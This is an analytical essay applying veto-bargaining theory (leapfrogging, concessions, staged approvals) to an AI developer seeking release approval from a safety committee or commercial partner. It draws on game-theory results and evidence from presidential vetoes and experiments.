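The proposition requires the density to stay above some positive number, but the example's density falls to zero at both ends. This makes little practical difference. If the developer gives 99% weight to the original density and 1% to a uniform density over ideal points from 0 to 1, the proposition applies. Every floor yields the same payoff, 0.5, under the uniform density, so the best floor stays at 0.773 and the developer's payoff from the menu falls by only 0.0005.

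The table compares the approaches using the original density. It measures the committee's gain by distance, as in the earlier example, and averages over all the committees the developer might face.

| Approach | Terms | Developer's expected payoff | Chance of no release | Committee's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single final offer | 0.816 | 0.544 | 33% | 0.266 |
| Final offer after the committee speaks | 0.809 or 1 | 0.548 | 33% | 0.271 |
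| Binding menu | Any breadth from 0.773 to 1 | 0.550 | 30% | 0.296 |
| Concessions to a patient committee | Close to the committee's ideal point | 0.500 | Close to 0 | 0.500 |

This developer gets about 8% less when it can return with another proposal than when it makes one final offer. The committee gains far more than the developer loses, mainly because it no longer has to choose between a release that is too broad and none at all. A veto-holder should therefore be wary of procedures that allow only one submission, while a developer may benefit from them.

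The developer loses nothing by conceding if the density falls throughout the range from 0 to 1, meaning that it considers more cautious committees more likely. The best menu then has no floor, so even a developer that could commit would let the committee choose. For example, if the density falls in a straight line from 1.5 at 0 to 0.5 at 1, letting the committee choose yields 0.417, while the best single offer, about 0.845, yields 0.385. Ali and colleagues show that with a falling density, every equilibrium gives the proposer the full commitment payoff when the range of ideal points extends down to 0 or below and both parties are patient, so a developer that expects a cautious committee has little to gain from a tough opening.

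When the best menu has a floor above the lower end of that range, no skimming equilibrium gets the proposer close to its commitment payoff, however patient the parties are. The proposer can do better only by departing from steady concessions, for instance by leapfrogging, which starts with terms that only cautious types will accept.

### Evidence from vetoes and experiments

Most of the evidence comes from American presidents and Congress. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but up to 20% of very important ones when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress often revised vetoed bills and passed them again, but these were mostly highly consequential bills, and a veto was usually the end for lesser ones. This fits the argument that rejecting an offer in the hope of better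 terms makes sense only when the proposer is likely to return with another.

In *Testing the Models*, Cameron (2000) estimated how far Congress moved between a vetoed bill and its successor by combining the roll-call votes on both bills with estimates of each legislator's preferences. The results confirmed that concessions are an important part of veto bargaining. But Ali and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that every new proposal is a concession, since earlier studies hadn't considered leapfrogging.

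Threats often came before concessions too. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann studied 443 bills from 1945 to 1992: all 162 vetoed bills above a minimum level of importance and a sample of 281 signed bills. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the 443. Congress made no concessions on 33 of the threatened bills, made some on 63, and gave the president everything he asked for on 10. These counts overstate how often threats fail, because the study deliberately overrepresents vetoed bills and all 33 bills without concessions were vetoed.

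The same data are evidence that veto threats don't bind presidents. After correcting for the sampling, Cameron and colleagues estimated that in 53% of cases involving a threat, Congress met only some of the president's objections and he signed anyway. Matthews's model predicts this, because in it a threat is a way of asking for better terms. When a committee rules out anything beyond a certain point, the developer should usually treat that limit as negotiable, unless giving way would visibly harm the committee.

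The wording of a threat can still indicate how likely a veto is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020), when Congress passed a bill despite a veto threat, presidents vetoed it more often if the threat said the president himself intended to veto it than if it said only that his advisers would recommend a veto. A committee that wants the developer to take its objections seriously could likewise reserve its strongest language for terms it will refuse.

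Other evidence suggests that many vetoes had little to do with hidden preferences. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* examines news reports from the days when Congress passed bills that presidents later vetoed, covering six Congresses in which the president faced the opposing party. Reporters described 30 of the vetoes as certain and 17 as threatened, with no sign that the president might relent, and expressed doubt about only 13. Gilmour also checked 86 fairly important bills that became law and found just one that Congress had passed under a standing veto threat, so threats at that late stage were seldom bluffs.

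Gilmour concludes that Congress often passed bills to provoke a veto and embarrass the president before voters. He tests only final passage, by which time earlier threats may already have led to concessions or revealed what the president would accept. His finding is therefore compatible with Cameron's evidence on threats, but it weakens the case that vetoes themselves usually happen because the proposer misjudged a hidden limit. A developer in a public dispute with a government might also submit terms it expects the government to refuse, so that it can blame the government for the delay. It would have less reason to do this with a board committee that meets in private.

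Laboratory evidence on vetoes is scarcer. When Cameron and McCarty reviewed the field in 2004, they knew of little or no experimental work by political scientists on veto games, especially with repeated proposals. In 2023, Ali and colleagues still recommended experiments to learn which equilibrium people settle on.

The closest well-studied case is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers typically offer more than the theory predicts, and responders sometimes choose nothing over a small share. Researchers still disagreed about the reasons when Cameron and McCarty wrote. The game has no equivalent of a release that is too narrow, so it cannot test skimming or leapfrogging. But the rejections do suggest that a committee with an ideal point of 0.4 may refuse a release of 0.79, even though the theory predicts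 that it will accept anything up to 0.8. A developer that wants to be confident of approval should propose a release that leaves the committee clearly better off than no release would.

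## Proposing the cautious agreement first

A developer that starts by proposing a broad release and concedes after each refusal finds it hard to stop conceding, because every refusal suggests that the committee is cautious. Ali and colleagues found that the developer can sometimes do better by first proposing a narrow release that only a cautious committee will accept, then asking for more if the committee refuses. They call this leapfrogging. Under certain conditions, the option to leapfrog lets a patient developer do almost as well as if it could commit to any sequence of proposals.

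### An example with two committees

Suppose the committee is either cautious, with an ideal point of 0.4, or permissive, with an ideal point that is now 0.7. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is permissive. The fallback is no release, and each party's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point.

The broadest release that both committees would accept is 0.8, the cautious committee's limit. The developer could instead aim for 0.4 from the cautious committee and 1 from the permissive one. Both releases are 0.3 away from the permissive committee's ideal point, so each is worth 0.4 to it and it is willing to take the broader one. If the narrow release were any broader than 0.4, the permissive committee would prefer it to full release. When the committee is permissive with probability μ, this pair gives the developer an expected payoff of

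0.4(1 − μ) + μ = 0.4 + 0.6μ,

which is more than 0.8 if μ is above 2/3. With μ at 0.8, it is 0.88.

A developer that could offer a binding menu would put both releases on it. A developer that makes one proposal at a time and cannot commit to the next has to choose an order. As Ali and colleagues point out in their slides, asking for 1 first and then 0.4 fails because the permissive committee would refuse 1, expecting the developer to drop to 0.8.

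With leapfrogging, the developer first proposes 0.4δ, where δ is the discount factor. If the committee refuses, the developer proposes 1 and keeps proposing it. For the permissive committee, accepting the narrow release is worth 0.4δ. Waiting for full release is worth 0.4 next period, which is also 0.4δ today. It is indifferent, and in equilibrium it refuses. The cautious committee accepts, because it gains 0.4δ from the narrow release and would rather have no release than a full one. The developer's expected payoff is

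0.2 × 0.4δ + 0.8 × δ × 1 = 0.88δ.

This is better than getting 0.8 immediately only if δ is above 0.8/0.88, or about 0.909. If δ is 0.99, the first proposal is 0.396 and the developer expects 0.871.

The plan works because only the permissive committee turns down 0.396, so a refusal is now good news for the developer. The permissive committee will accept full release if it expects nothing better, so after a refusal the developer has no reason to propose anything narrower, and the committee knows this. A seller can't use the same plan, because the buyer who values the item most would accept a low opening price, whereas a permissive committee may turn down terms that a cautious one accepts.

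With these numbers, the developer can be fairly confident about what a refusal means. A cautious committee that refused 0.396 in the hope of getting its ideal point next period would gain nothing even if it succeeded, because a release of 0.4 next period is worth 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 today.

Misjudging the permissive committee is more dangerous. If its ideal point is 0.65 rather than 0.7, full release next period is worth only 0.297 to it, and it will accept 0.396. The developer then gets less than half of the 0.8 that either committee would have approved. Opening at 0.297 would avoid this, and the developer would lose only about 0.02 on average if the ideal point is 0.7. But a cautious committee offered 0.297 might refuse in the hope of 0.4, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was permissive.

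### When leapfrogging is an equilibrium

Because the committee is probably permissive, the developer may want to ask for full release first. Proposition 1 in Ali and colleagues describes an equilibrium for each of three cases, depending on how likely the permissive type is. If the permissive type is unlikely, the developer starts above 0.8 and concedes until its proposal reaches 0.8. If the permissive type is moderately likely, the developer leapfrogs. If it is very likely, the developer asks for full release first and may leapfrog after a refusal.

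As δ approaches 1, the boundary between the first two cases approaches 2/3. The appendix to Ali and colleagues gives an equation for the other boundary, where the developer is indifferent between leapfrogging and asking for 1 first. If the developer asks for 1, the permissive committee refuses with probability r, set so that a refusal lowers the developer's belief to the lower boundary. If that boundary is 2/3, r = 2(1 − μ)/μ.

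Compared with leapfrogging, asking for 1 first delays agreement with the cautious committee by one period. Agreement with the permissive committee comes one period sooner if it accepts and one period later if it refuses. For very patient parties, the costs and benefits balance when

0.4(1 − μ) = μ(1 − 2r).

Substituting for r gives μ = 4.4/5.4, or about 0.815, so a probability of 0.8 falls just inside the leapfrogging case. At a probability of 0.9, the developer would ask for full release and the permissive committee would accept about 78% of the time. After a refusal, the developer would choose at random between conceding and leapfrogging.

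Leapfrogging also requires the parties to be more patient than the comparison with 0.8 suggested. A developer that makes concessions can first propose 1.4 − 0.6δ, the most the permissive committee will accept when it expects 0.8 next. This plan yields more than leapfrogging (1.12 − 0.32δ against 0.88δ) unless δ is above about 0.933. Leapfrogging is the equilibrium in Proposition 1 only above that level.

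Full commitment would be worth more than either plan. Ali and colleagues describe a developer that binds itself to propose 1 for a long time and then drop to 0.8. The permissive committee gains 0.4 from full release now and 0.6 from a release of 0.8 later, so it accepts at once if waiting would destroy a third of the later agreement's value. The cautious committee has to wait for 0.8. A very patient developer can expect at least

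0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (2/3) × 0.8,

or about 0.907. The table compares the plans when δ is 0.99, in which case the developer has to hold out for 41 periods.

| Developer's plan | Outcome with cautious committee | Outcome with permissive committee | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose 0.8 | 0.8 at once | 0.8 at once | 0.800 |
| Propose 0.806, then 0.8 | 0.8 after one refusal | 0.806 at once | 0.803 |
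| Leapfrog: propose 0.396, then 1 | 0.396 at once | 1 after one refusal | 0.871 |
| Offer a binding menu of 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 at once | 1 at once | 0.880 |
| Commit to 1 for 41 periods, then 0.8 | 0.8 after 41 refusals | 1 at once | 0.906 |

Leapfrogging gives the cautious committee almost exactly the release it wants, whereas a proposal of 0.8 would have left it no better off than no release. The permissive committee does worse, with its gain falling from 0.6 to about 0.4. The expected gain across the two falls from 0.48 to 0.396. A veto-holder setting up a review process before it knows how cautious it will be would therefore prefer the developer to propose 0.8.

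### The general result

Committees can have many more than two possible ideal points. The main theorem covers this more realistic case. Under its assumptions, leapfrogging also lets the developer get as much without commitment as with it.

Theorem 1 builds on Lemma 1, which shows that no bargaining plan can beat the best mechanism the developer could offer at the outset. That mechanism may include lotteries between releases. In the two-type example, lotteries can do better than a menu of fixed releases, which is why a committed developer can get more than 0.88. Theorem 1 excludes such cases by assuming that the best mechanism is a menu of every release from a floor, c*, up to 1.

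Ali and colleagues also assume that the developer's payoff is concave, meaning that each further step towards full release adds no more than the last. The committee's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal point. Its possible ideal points fill an interval that stops at or below 1, and the probability density is neither infinite nor arbitrarily close to zero anywhere in that interval. An equilibrium must exist for every discount factor and every belief about the ideal point that meets these conditions.

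Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, for any small shortfall ε, some equilibrium gives the developer at least its commitment payoff minus ε if both parties are patient enough. In the earlier example with ideal points from 0 to 1, adjusted slightly to meet the density condition, the developer could expect about 0.550 instead of the 0.500 it gets from steady concessions.

The proof starts with a developer that has already ruled out ideal points above the floor, which is 0.773 in that example. It can propose no release first and then 0.773. Committees with ideal points below 0.387 accept the first proposal because 0.773 would be no better for them than no release. The others wait for 0.773. Once a committee has rejected the first proposal, the developer knows that its ideal point is between 0.387 and 0.773. The developer has no reason to concede, because 0.773 is the best it could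 get from such committees even with commitment. If a committee refused 0.773, the developer would conclude that its ideal point was at the top of the range and ask for more, so the committee accepts.

Ali and colleagues then add more permissive committees a few at a time. Each time, the developer can open with a broader proposal that only the new committees accept. The others refuse and continue as they would have without the new committees. Repeating this step extends the proof to the whole range. The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't identify what the parties do in it, because the developer may have an even better option than leapfrogging.

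Proposition 3 describes one such equilibrium. It applies when letting the committee choose freely is not the developer's best menu, and either the lowest possible ideal point is 0 or below or the highest is at most 0.5. The developer first proposes no release. Committees with ideal points between 0 and c*/2 accept, which ends the talks. If the committee refuses, the developer proposes a broad release and then concedes in small steps, stopping at c*. In the example, the outcome is almost the same as with the binding menu described earlier.

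The first proposal has to be so low because a committee with an ideal point just above 0.387 gains almost nothing from 0.773, so it would accept even a very narrow release if the developer offered one first. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that accepting a proposal of no release is an odd choice, since a committee can never gain by it and might lose. They use it for mathematical convenience, and note that if the parties can only choose from separate release levels, the first proposal can sometimes be slightly above 0.

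In Proposition 3, the developer starts by proposing no release. If it opened with any positive release, both sides would switch to the equilibrium in which it concedes nearly everything, and it would earn less. Theorem 1 does not depend on this threat, and would hold even if the equilibrium with steady concessions did not exist.

Proposition 4 shows that leapfrogging is necessary when the best menu is essentially unique and its floor is high enough to exclude some committees that would have accepted a narrower release. Under these conditions, steady concessions fall short because the developer won't leave committees below 0.387 with nothing once they are the only ones left. In any equilibrium that comes close to the commitment payoff, a cautious committee must sometimes accept a proposal that a more permissive one refuses, and the developer must sometimes ask for more after a refusal.

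Leapfrogging is unnecessary when the best menu has no floor, as with the falling density described earlier.

### How norms decide the outcome

Theorem 1 proves only that a good equilibrium exists. In the example with ideal points from 0 to 1, the equilibrium with steady concessions also exists, and when the parties are patient, no equilibrium gives the developer noticeably less than that one. Ali and colleagues attribute the choice between equilibria to norms, or shared expectations about how each side will respond. Compared with making a single final offer, being able to return with another proposal leaves the developer only about 0.006 better off under the most favourable norm and about 0.044 worse off under the least favourable.

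The committee has the opposite interest, because it gains most when the developer concedes steadily. If a developer has always narrowed its proposals after a refusal, the committee will probably expect another concession and hold out for better terms. If either side announces a new strategy, the other will change its expectations only if it believes the announcement.

Norms matter less once the developer knows the committee's preferences. In the two-type example, a committee that refuses the narrow release reveals that it is permissive, and Primo's result then implies that full release is the only possible outcome. With many possible ideal points, a refusal rules out only some of them, so the parties' expectations still affect what happens next.

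Other kinds of bargaining have a similar range of outcomes. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) studies a data broker that cannot commit to its future offers. When the parties are patient and the broker uses simple contracts, its equilibrium payoffs include an interval that reaches almost to the commitment payoff. Under another interpretation of the model, the broker can separate kinds of buyer within a single period, and it then gets the full commitment payoff immediately, however patient the parties are.

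A developer might be able to do the same by submitting several release plans together. Ali and colleagues cite models in which a seller that offers a new menu each period gets its commitment payoff in the only equilibrium, but they leave open whether menus would have this effect in veto bargaining. In the two-type example, a menu of 0.4 and 1 looks promising because the cautious committee can take its ideal point and so has no reason to refuse both options. If the committee refuses both, the developer can infer that it is permissive and keep asking for 1. If this works and the rules allow it, submitting both plans at once would give the developer 0.88 without the delay of leapfrogging.

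### Whether real committees fit the model

This approach works only if the permissive committee refuses a release for being too narrow, which a safety committee may be reluctant to do. The known powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, do not include demanding a broader release, and its members might find it hard to explain why they had rejected a cautious plan. If a permissive committee would approve any narrow release that was better than nothing, the developer would get 0.396 from both types of committee and would have done better to propose 0.8.

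A business partner that makes money from selling the model is more likely to refuse. If a developer offers access for a few hundred vetted organisations, a partner that planned a public product may decide the deal is not worth having. Leapfrogging therefore suits a commercial veto-holder better than one whose only job is safety. Even then, the developer should propose slightly less than 0.396, because at exactly that level the permissive type gains nothing by refusing.

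The parties also have to be patient, and how patient depends on how often the developer can make a proposal. If it can propose every month, a discount factor of 0.933 means that agreement in a year must be worth about 44% as much as agreement today. If the committee meets only once a quarter, the figure rises to about 76%. A developer that expects rivals to overtake its model within months could meet the monthly requirement but not the quarterly one. In that case, it should propose 0.8 or make a quick concession. The bargaining model also uses the same discount factor for both parties, although a developer losing sales may be less patient than its safety committee.

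Acceptance must also be final, as Ali and colleagues assume, especially when the developer first proposes no release. If the committee accepts, the model simply remains unreleased, and the developer would like to return the next week to propose a narrow release. A committee that expected this would not treat its acceptance as final. In a staged release, both sides usually expect further proposals after the first approval, so a permissive committee might accept a narrow release as a first step towards a broader one. The developer could then no longer tell the two types of committee apart by their answers.

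Finally, the developer needs a reasonable idea of the possible ideal points and how likely they are. In the two-type example, it should leapfrog if the chance of a permissive committee is 80% but propose 0.8 if the chance is 60%. A developer approaching a new committee may not be able to tell these cases apart. Proposing 0.8 is then safer, because both types accept it and, if the true probability is 80%, the developer loses at most 0.08 compared with the best menu.

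### Extensions and experiments since 2023

No one seems to have published a challenge to the theorem itself. Later work has mostly changed the assumptions about who votes, what they know and what happens after a vote.

In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studied a committee whose members each have private information about which policies suit them. He mentions leapfrogging but focuses on equilibria in which the proposer makes concessions, and he found that concessions can work well if the cautious and permissive ideal points are far enough apart. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.7. The permissive committee likes 0.8 and 0.6 equally, so a patient developer can propose just under 0.8 and, if that is rejected, drop to 0.6, the cautious committee's limit. If the chance of a permissive committee is 40%, the developer expects about 0.68, compared with 0.60 from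 the best single offer. In the main two-type example, the cautious committee's limit of 0.8 is too close to what the permissive committee wants for this to work.

Evdokimov also found that a stricter voting rule can help the proposer. If one more vote is required, the proposer may have to win over a more cautious member, which would leave it with a narrower release to fall back on eventually. A better-informed voter who favours a broader release likes this fallback less, and so accepts a broader first proposal. This happens only when members' preferences differ moderately. When all members have equally precise information and at least two must agree, the proposer can do as well as if it knew their preferences, provided everyone is very patient and the information is nearly perfect. Evdokimov notes, however, that his model has many possible equilibria, and these results describe the best ones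 for the proposer.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that acceptance ends the bargaining. Instead, each successful vote changes the status quo for the next proposal. The proposer cannot commit to future proposals but still gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo. This suggests that continued bargaining can help a proposer, although the result concerns legislatures voting on a rich set of policies, not a single veto-holder deciding how far to go along one dimension.

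In *From Design to Disclosure*, the veto-holder can send a message about the outcome it most prefers before the proposer makes its only proposal. The messages it can send may depend on that preference. If a safety committee could prove something about its risk tolerance in this way, the developer would have less need to learn from refusals.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap*, published in November 2026, considers a proposer that privately sees several possible policies and puts one forward for another party's approval. The approving party may be unable to evaluate the proposal, and then has to wonder whether the proposer picked it for selfish reasons. In one example, there are eight policies, and the approving party has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal. The proposer puts forward something that benefits both sides about 84% of the time. But when the approving party cannot judge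 the proposal, it approves only about 17% of the time, and overall about two-thirds of proposals fail.

Leapfrogging depends on the developer interpreting a refusal correctly. A committee that cannot judge a model's risks might reject a narrow release because it suspects that the developer is hiding something. The developer would wrongly conclude that the committee wanted a broader release and ask for full release, which would probably make the committee more suspicious. Before asking for more, the developer should find out whether the committee thought the release was too narrow or did not trust the evidence.

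Nobody appears to have published a laboratory test of leapfrogging since Ali and colleagues called for experiments. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* reports the closest experiments. In that older study, people repeatedly divided a sum of money, and each agreement became the status quo for the next round. As its theory predicted, the player with a veto gradually moved towards taking everything. Players in that game always want more money, so none would reject an offer for being too generous. A test of leapfrogging would have to give some participants an ideal point in the middle of the scale, keep it secret from the proposer, and see whether the permissive ones refuse a narrow agreement.

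## When an approved stage is not the last one

Leapfrogging works only if an accepted proposal is final, but a developer that wins approval for a limited preview usually returns to ask for a wider release. Ali and colleagues mention a version of their game in which each agreement becomes the status quo for the next negotiation, but leave it for future work. Economists have studied renegotiation between sellers and buyers since the 1980s, but research on political bargaining in which agreements become the next status quo has generally left out private information. There seems to be no theorem for a staged release in which the committee's ideal point is hidden, so the likely effects have to be inferred from simple examples and models of related problems.

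### If the developer can reopen a narrow agreement

In the earlier two-type example, the cautious committee has an ideal point of 0.4 and the permissive committee 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, the developer first proposes 0.38 and asks for full release if the committee refuses. The calculation below extends that example and is not in Ali and colleagues' paper.

If acceptance is final, the permissive committee gains 0.38 whether it accepts or refuses, and in equilibrium it refuses.

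Now suppose that an approval lasts only until the developer's next proposal. The permissive committee can approve 0.38, live with it for one period and then approve full release, which is worth 0.4 to it. The first period has a weight of 0.05 and everything after it a weight of 0.95, so this is worth

0.05 × 0.38 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.399.

That is more than the 0.38 it gets by refusing. Both committees therefore accept the narrow release, and the developer learns nothing from their answer.

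The permissive committee may do even better by accepting 0.38. If the developer expects only a cautious committee to accept 0.38, it will treat acceptance as proof that the committee is cautious. A cautious committee that has already accepted 0.38 will approve at most 0.42, so the developer will ask for 0.42 next. The permissive committee prefers 0.42 to full release.

| Permissive committee's response to 0.38 | What follows | Value to the committee |
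|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Full release next period | 0.380 |
| Accept, with a final agreement | 0.38 permanently | 0.380 |
| Accept, with an open agreement | Full release next period | 0.399 |
| Accept, and pass for a cautious committee | 0.42 next period | 0.418 |

Making the first proposal narrower doesn't help. If the developer first proposes 0.3, a cautious committee will later approve up to 0.5, and a permissive committee gains 0.49 if the developer mistakes it for a cautious one.

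Once both types of committee have accepted a release of 0.38, the developer still thinks there is an 80% chance that the committee is permissive. But if the developer asks for full release, a permissive committee has a reason to refuse, because the developer might then conclude that the committee is cautious and lower its request to 0.42. A permissive committee would wait up to 13 periods for that, and the release would stay at 0.38 in the meantime.

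Opening at 0.8 avoids this problem. Both committees approve it. Neither will later approve anything broader, because 0.8 is already above both ideal points, so the developer doesn't have to promise that it won't ask for more.

Leapfrogging therefore requires the developer to commit to leaving an accepted agreement alone, but not to commit to what it will propose after a refusal.

Committing to stop at an approved stage is hard because both sides may later want to change the agreement. A cautious committee that has approved 0.38 and the developer would both prefer 0.4. If they can change the terms by mutual consent, they will, and a permissive committee that foresees the move to 0.4 also gains 0.399 by accepting. A promise between the two parties is not enough when either would release the other from it. The agreement needs a rule they can't waive or an outsider who can enforce it.

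### How each stage changes the next limit

Open stages cause a different problem when the developer knows the committee's ideal point. Each approved stage becomes the next fallback and lowers the limit on what the committee will approve. The table shows the effect for a committee with an ideal point of 0.4.

| Stage already in place | Broadest release the committee will then approve | Committee's gain at that limit |
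|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Expansion stops at a stage of 0.4 because that is exactly what the committee wants. A developer that offers a modest preview as a gesture of goodwill may therefore get nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.95, taking 0.2 for one period and 0.6 afterwards is worth 0.58 to the developer, compared with 0.8 for a single proposal of 0.8.

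Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, studied this kind of bargaining over two periods. A proposer and a veto player agree on a policy in the first period, and it becomes the status quo in the second. Each may lose power in between, and nobody knows for certain who will replace them, but the preferences of whoever is in power are common knowledge.

If the veto player is certain to stay, it accepts the same first proposals whether or not it thinks ahead. On the release scale, a committee that approves 0.2 will end up with 0.2 or, at most, 0.6. Both are 0.2 away from its ideal point of 0.4, so it never loses what it gained from the first stage. A committee that knows what it wants and keeps its power to refuse therefore has little reason to reject a narrow stage for fear of later ones. It should even prefer a narrow first stage to a single broad proposal, while the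 developer prefers the broad proposal.

The advice changes if a different veto-holder will decide on the next stage. Suppose a committee with an ideal point of 0.6 will replace the current one, whose ideal point is 0.4. If the developer takes 0.8 now, the new committee will approve nothing broader. If the developer takes only 0.2, the new committee will approve full release, at 1, because 0.2 and 1 are equally far from 0.6. The smaller step is better for the developer if it puts more than three-quarters of its weight on the second period, as long as the current committee judges each proposal only by its immediate effect.

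Buisseret and Bernhardt call this "stepping back to leap forward". One of their examples is the British Labour government's attempt in 1969 to weaken the House of Lords. Left-wing Labour members led by Michael Foot, who wanted to abolish the chamber, helped defeat the plan. Foot feared that reform would make the Lords more legitimate and so help it survive.

The proposer has the opposite incentive if it expects deadlock. Whatever is in place when the deadlock begins will remain in place, so the proposer should get as much as it can beforehand. A developer that expects a future government to refuse every expansion would try to complete its release early, and the current veto-holder should expect it to hurry.

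A far-sighted committee can upset the developer's plan to hold back, but it may not benefit from doing so. In the example with a change of committee, suppose the second period carries 80% of the weight for both sides. If the current committee refuses everything, it gets no release now and full release later, a weighted average of 0.56 away from its ideal point. It would therefore approve anything up to 0.96 today, because the new committee would leave such a release unchanged. The short-sighted committee, which approves 0.2 and then sees full release, ends up a weighted average of only 0.52 away. Buisseret and Bernhardt conclude more generally that foresight can hurt a veto player because the player can no longer credibly refuse an extreme proposal.

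Their results cover only two periods and leave out hidden preferences, so they cannot show what a committee reveals by approving a stage. Models with more periods are usually about money. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) models three players who split a budget in every period. The last split is the status quo, and one player always has a veto. The veto player can't always take everything in the long run, because the other two protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares. This qualifies an older prediction that the veto player will gradually move towards taking the whole budget. But in this model a share is never too large for the player who gets it, so the model doesn't predict where a staged release would stop.

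### Why parties without commitment move gradually

One reason to choose stages, even if they weaken the developer's position, is that winning consent for everything at once can cost too much. In *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints* (1992), Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland study this problem in the reform of Eastern European industry after communism. They describe a government that wants to cut jobs and make the remaining employees work harder. The government controls the agenda, but it needs the workers' approval, by unanimity or by majority, and wants to pay them as little as possible.

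*The virtues of gradualism and legitimacy* (1992) models a reform in which only the workers know how good their prospects are elsewhere. The government has to compensate those who leave, which can cost so much that a partial reform is better than a full one. In that case, a government that cannot commit to its future plans does best to reform gradually.

A developer facing a safety committee with hidden preferences is in a similar position to the government, since approval for full release may be too hard to win in one step. However, the government can pay workers for their consent, whereas a developer shouldn't pay its committee for approval. The committee also stays to vote on the next stage, while workers who accept the government's terms leave the industry.

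According to the same paper, a government that controls the agenda can win majority approval for a plan that harms the majority over time, by threatening to build a different majority for its next proposal. Members of a safety committee that decides by majority could face similar pressure. One member might approve a first stage they dislike because they fear the others will agree to something worse without their vote. Members who discuss the whole sequence before voting on its first stage would be harder to divide.

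The early stages of a gradual plan can also change who wants the next one. In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland compare gradual reform with a "big bang" when the outcome is uncertain. They find that a gradual package may be easier to start, and that its early steps should create groups with an interest in the later ones. The first users of an AI model are one such group. If hospitals come to depend on a preview, they will lobby for the next stage and resist a recall. A veto-holder should therefore consider who gets access first, as well as how many people do.

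*Economic reforms and political constraints* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a country cannot agree on reforms because they hurt well-organised interest groups. When these groups have vetoes and nobody can commit to future policy, sometimes only a far-reaching reform can succeed, even if it is costly. The model is meant to explain why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

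A gradual plan can fail halfway because a group that has already received its benefit has no reason to accept its share of the burden later, and those who bear the burden first can foresee this. The same problem would arise if a developer asked for wider access now and offered stronger safeguards at the next stage. Once it had the access, it would have less reason to add the safeguards. A committee that might approve access and safeguards together could reasonably refuse to approve the access first.

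The two lines of research are compatible. Splitting a release into stages makes sense when each stage is acceptable on its own. If one side accepts a stage only because of what it will receive later, the parties should put both into one proposal.

Parties may also move slowly because an offer can strengthen the other side even if the talks fail. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) analyses talks that either party can leave at any time. A concession by one party raises the other's payoff from walking away, although both would still do better with an agreement. Compte and Jehiel found that this rise in payoff alone forces the parties to concede gradually.

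For example, a regulator might settle a failed negotiation halfway between the two sides' last positions. If the developer asks for 1 and the committee for 0.4, the result is 0.7. If the developer first drops to 0.8, the result is 0.6. This concession improves the committee's outcome if talks fail, so the committee has less reason to agree. The effect disappears if a failed negotiation leads to no release regardless of what the developer has offered, as in the simplest version of veto bargaining.

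Compte and Jehiel apply the same reasoning to joint projects that the parties can leave partly finished. An approved preview is like a partly finished project. The more useful it is to the committee, the more easily the committee can stop there. If the committee is a business partner, for instance, the developer might save the features the partner wants most for a later stage.

### Small stages as protection against broken terms

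So far, the committee has been sure that the developer will respect each stage's terms. If the committee is unsure, the prospect of another stage can help it. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) studied a seller who must invest before the buyer pays, when no contract can force the buyer to pay. A single large investment would fail because the buyer could take the benefit without paying. But the seller can invest in smaller and smaller instalments, and the buyer will pay for each one to avoid losing the rest.

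A committee can use later approvals in the same way. A developer at 0.3 that wants to reach 0.5 will lose the chance if it breaks the terms of the current stage. The incentive to comply shrinks as the release nears its final breadth, and disappears once the developer has nothing left to ask for. The committee therefore needs another way to enforce the terms of the last stage.

The size of each step matters too. In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners jointly choose the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. Watson's earlier *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) found that partners still start small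 even when they can revise their plans. A strong condition on renegotiation singles out one equilibrium of this kind, although untrustworthy partners reveal themselves more slowly in it.

*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) simplifies the problem by giving only one side private information. In each period, a principal sets the size of a project, and an agent cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship, and only the agent knows how much it would gain by betraying. The principal wants untrustworthy agents to reveal themselves while the project is small, but these agents will behave well and betray later if the project is about to grow quickly.

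Suppose that cooperating on a full-sized project is worth 1 to the agent each period, while betraying the principal is worth 25. With a discount factor of 0.95, cooperating at full size forever is worth 20, so this agent will betray at some point. It will betray now rather than next period only if the project grows by about 1% or less in between. Once the untrustworthy agents have gone, the principal can grow the project faster.

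In a staged release, the committee is the principal and the developer is the agent. If a developer has followed the rules for three months with 500 users and expects 50 million in the next stage, its good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how it will behave then. The same record would be stronger evidence if the next stage were only slightly larger.

Experiments broadly support starting small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and, in some treatments, choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. Players used small first stakes to get cooperation going, which depends on the second-round stakes being larger, but not too much larger. Hua and Watson also cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, in which people with very little information about their partners built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

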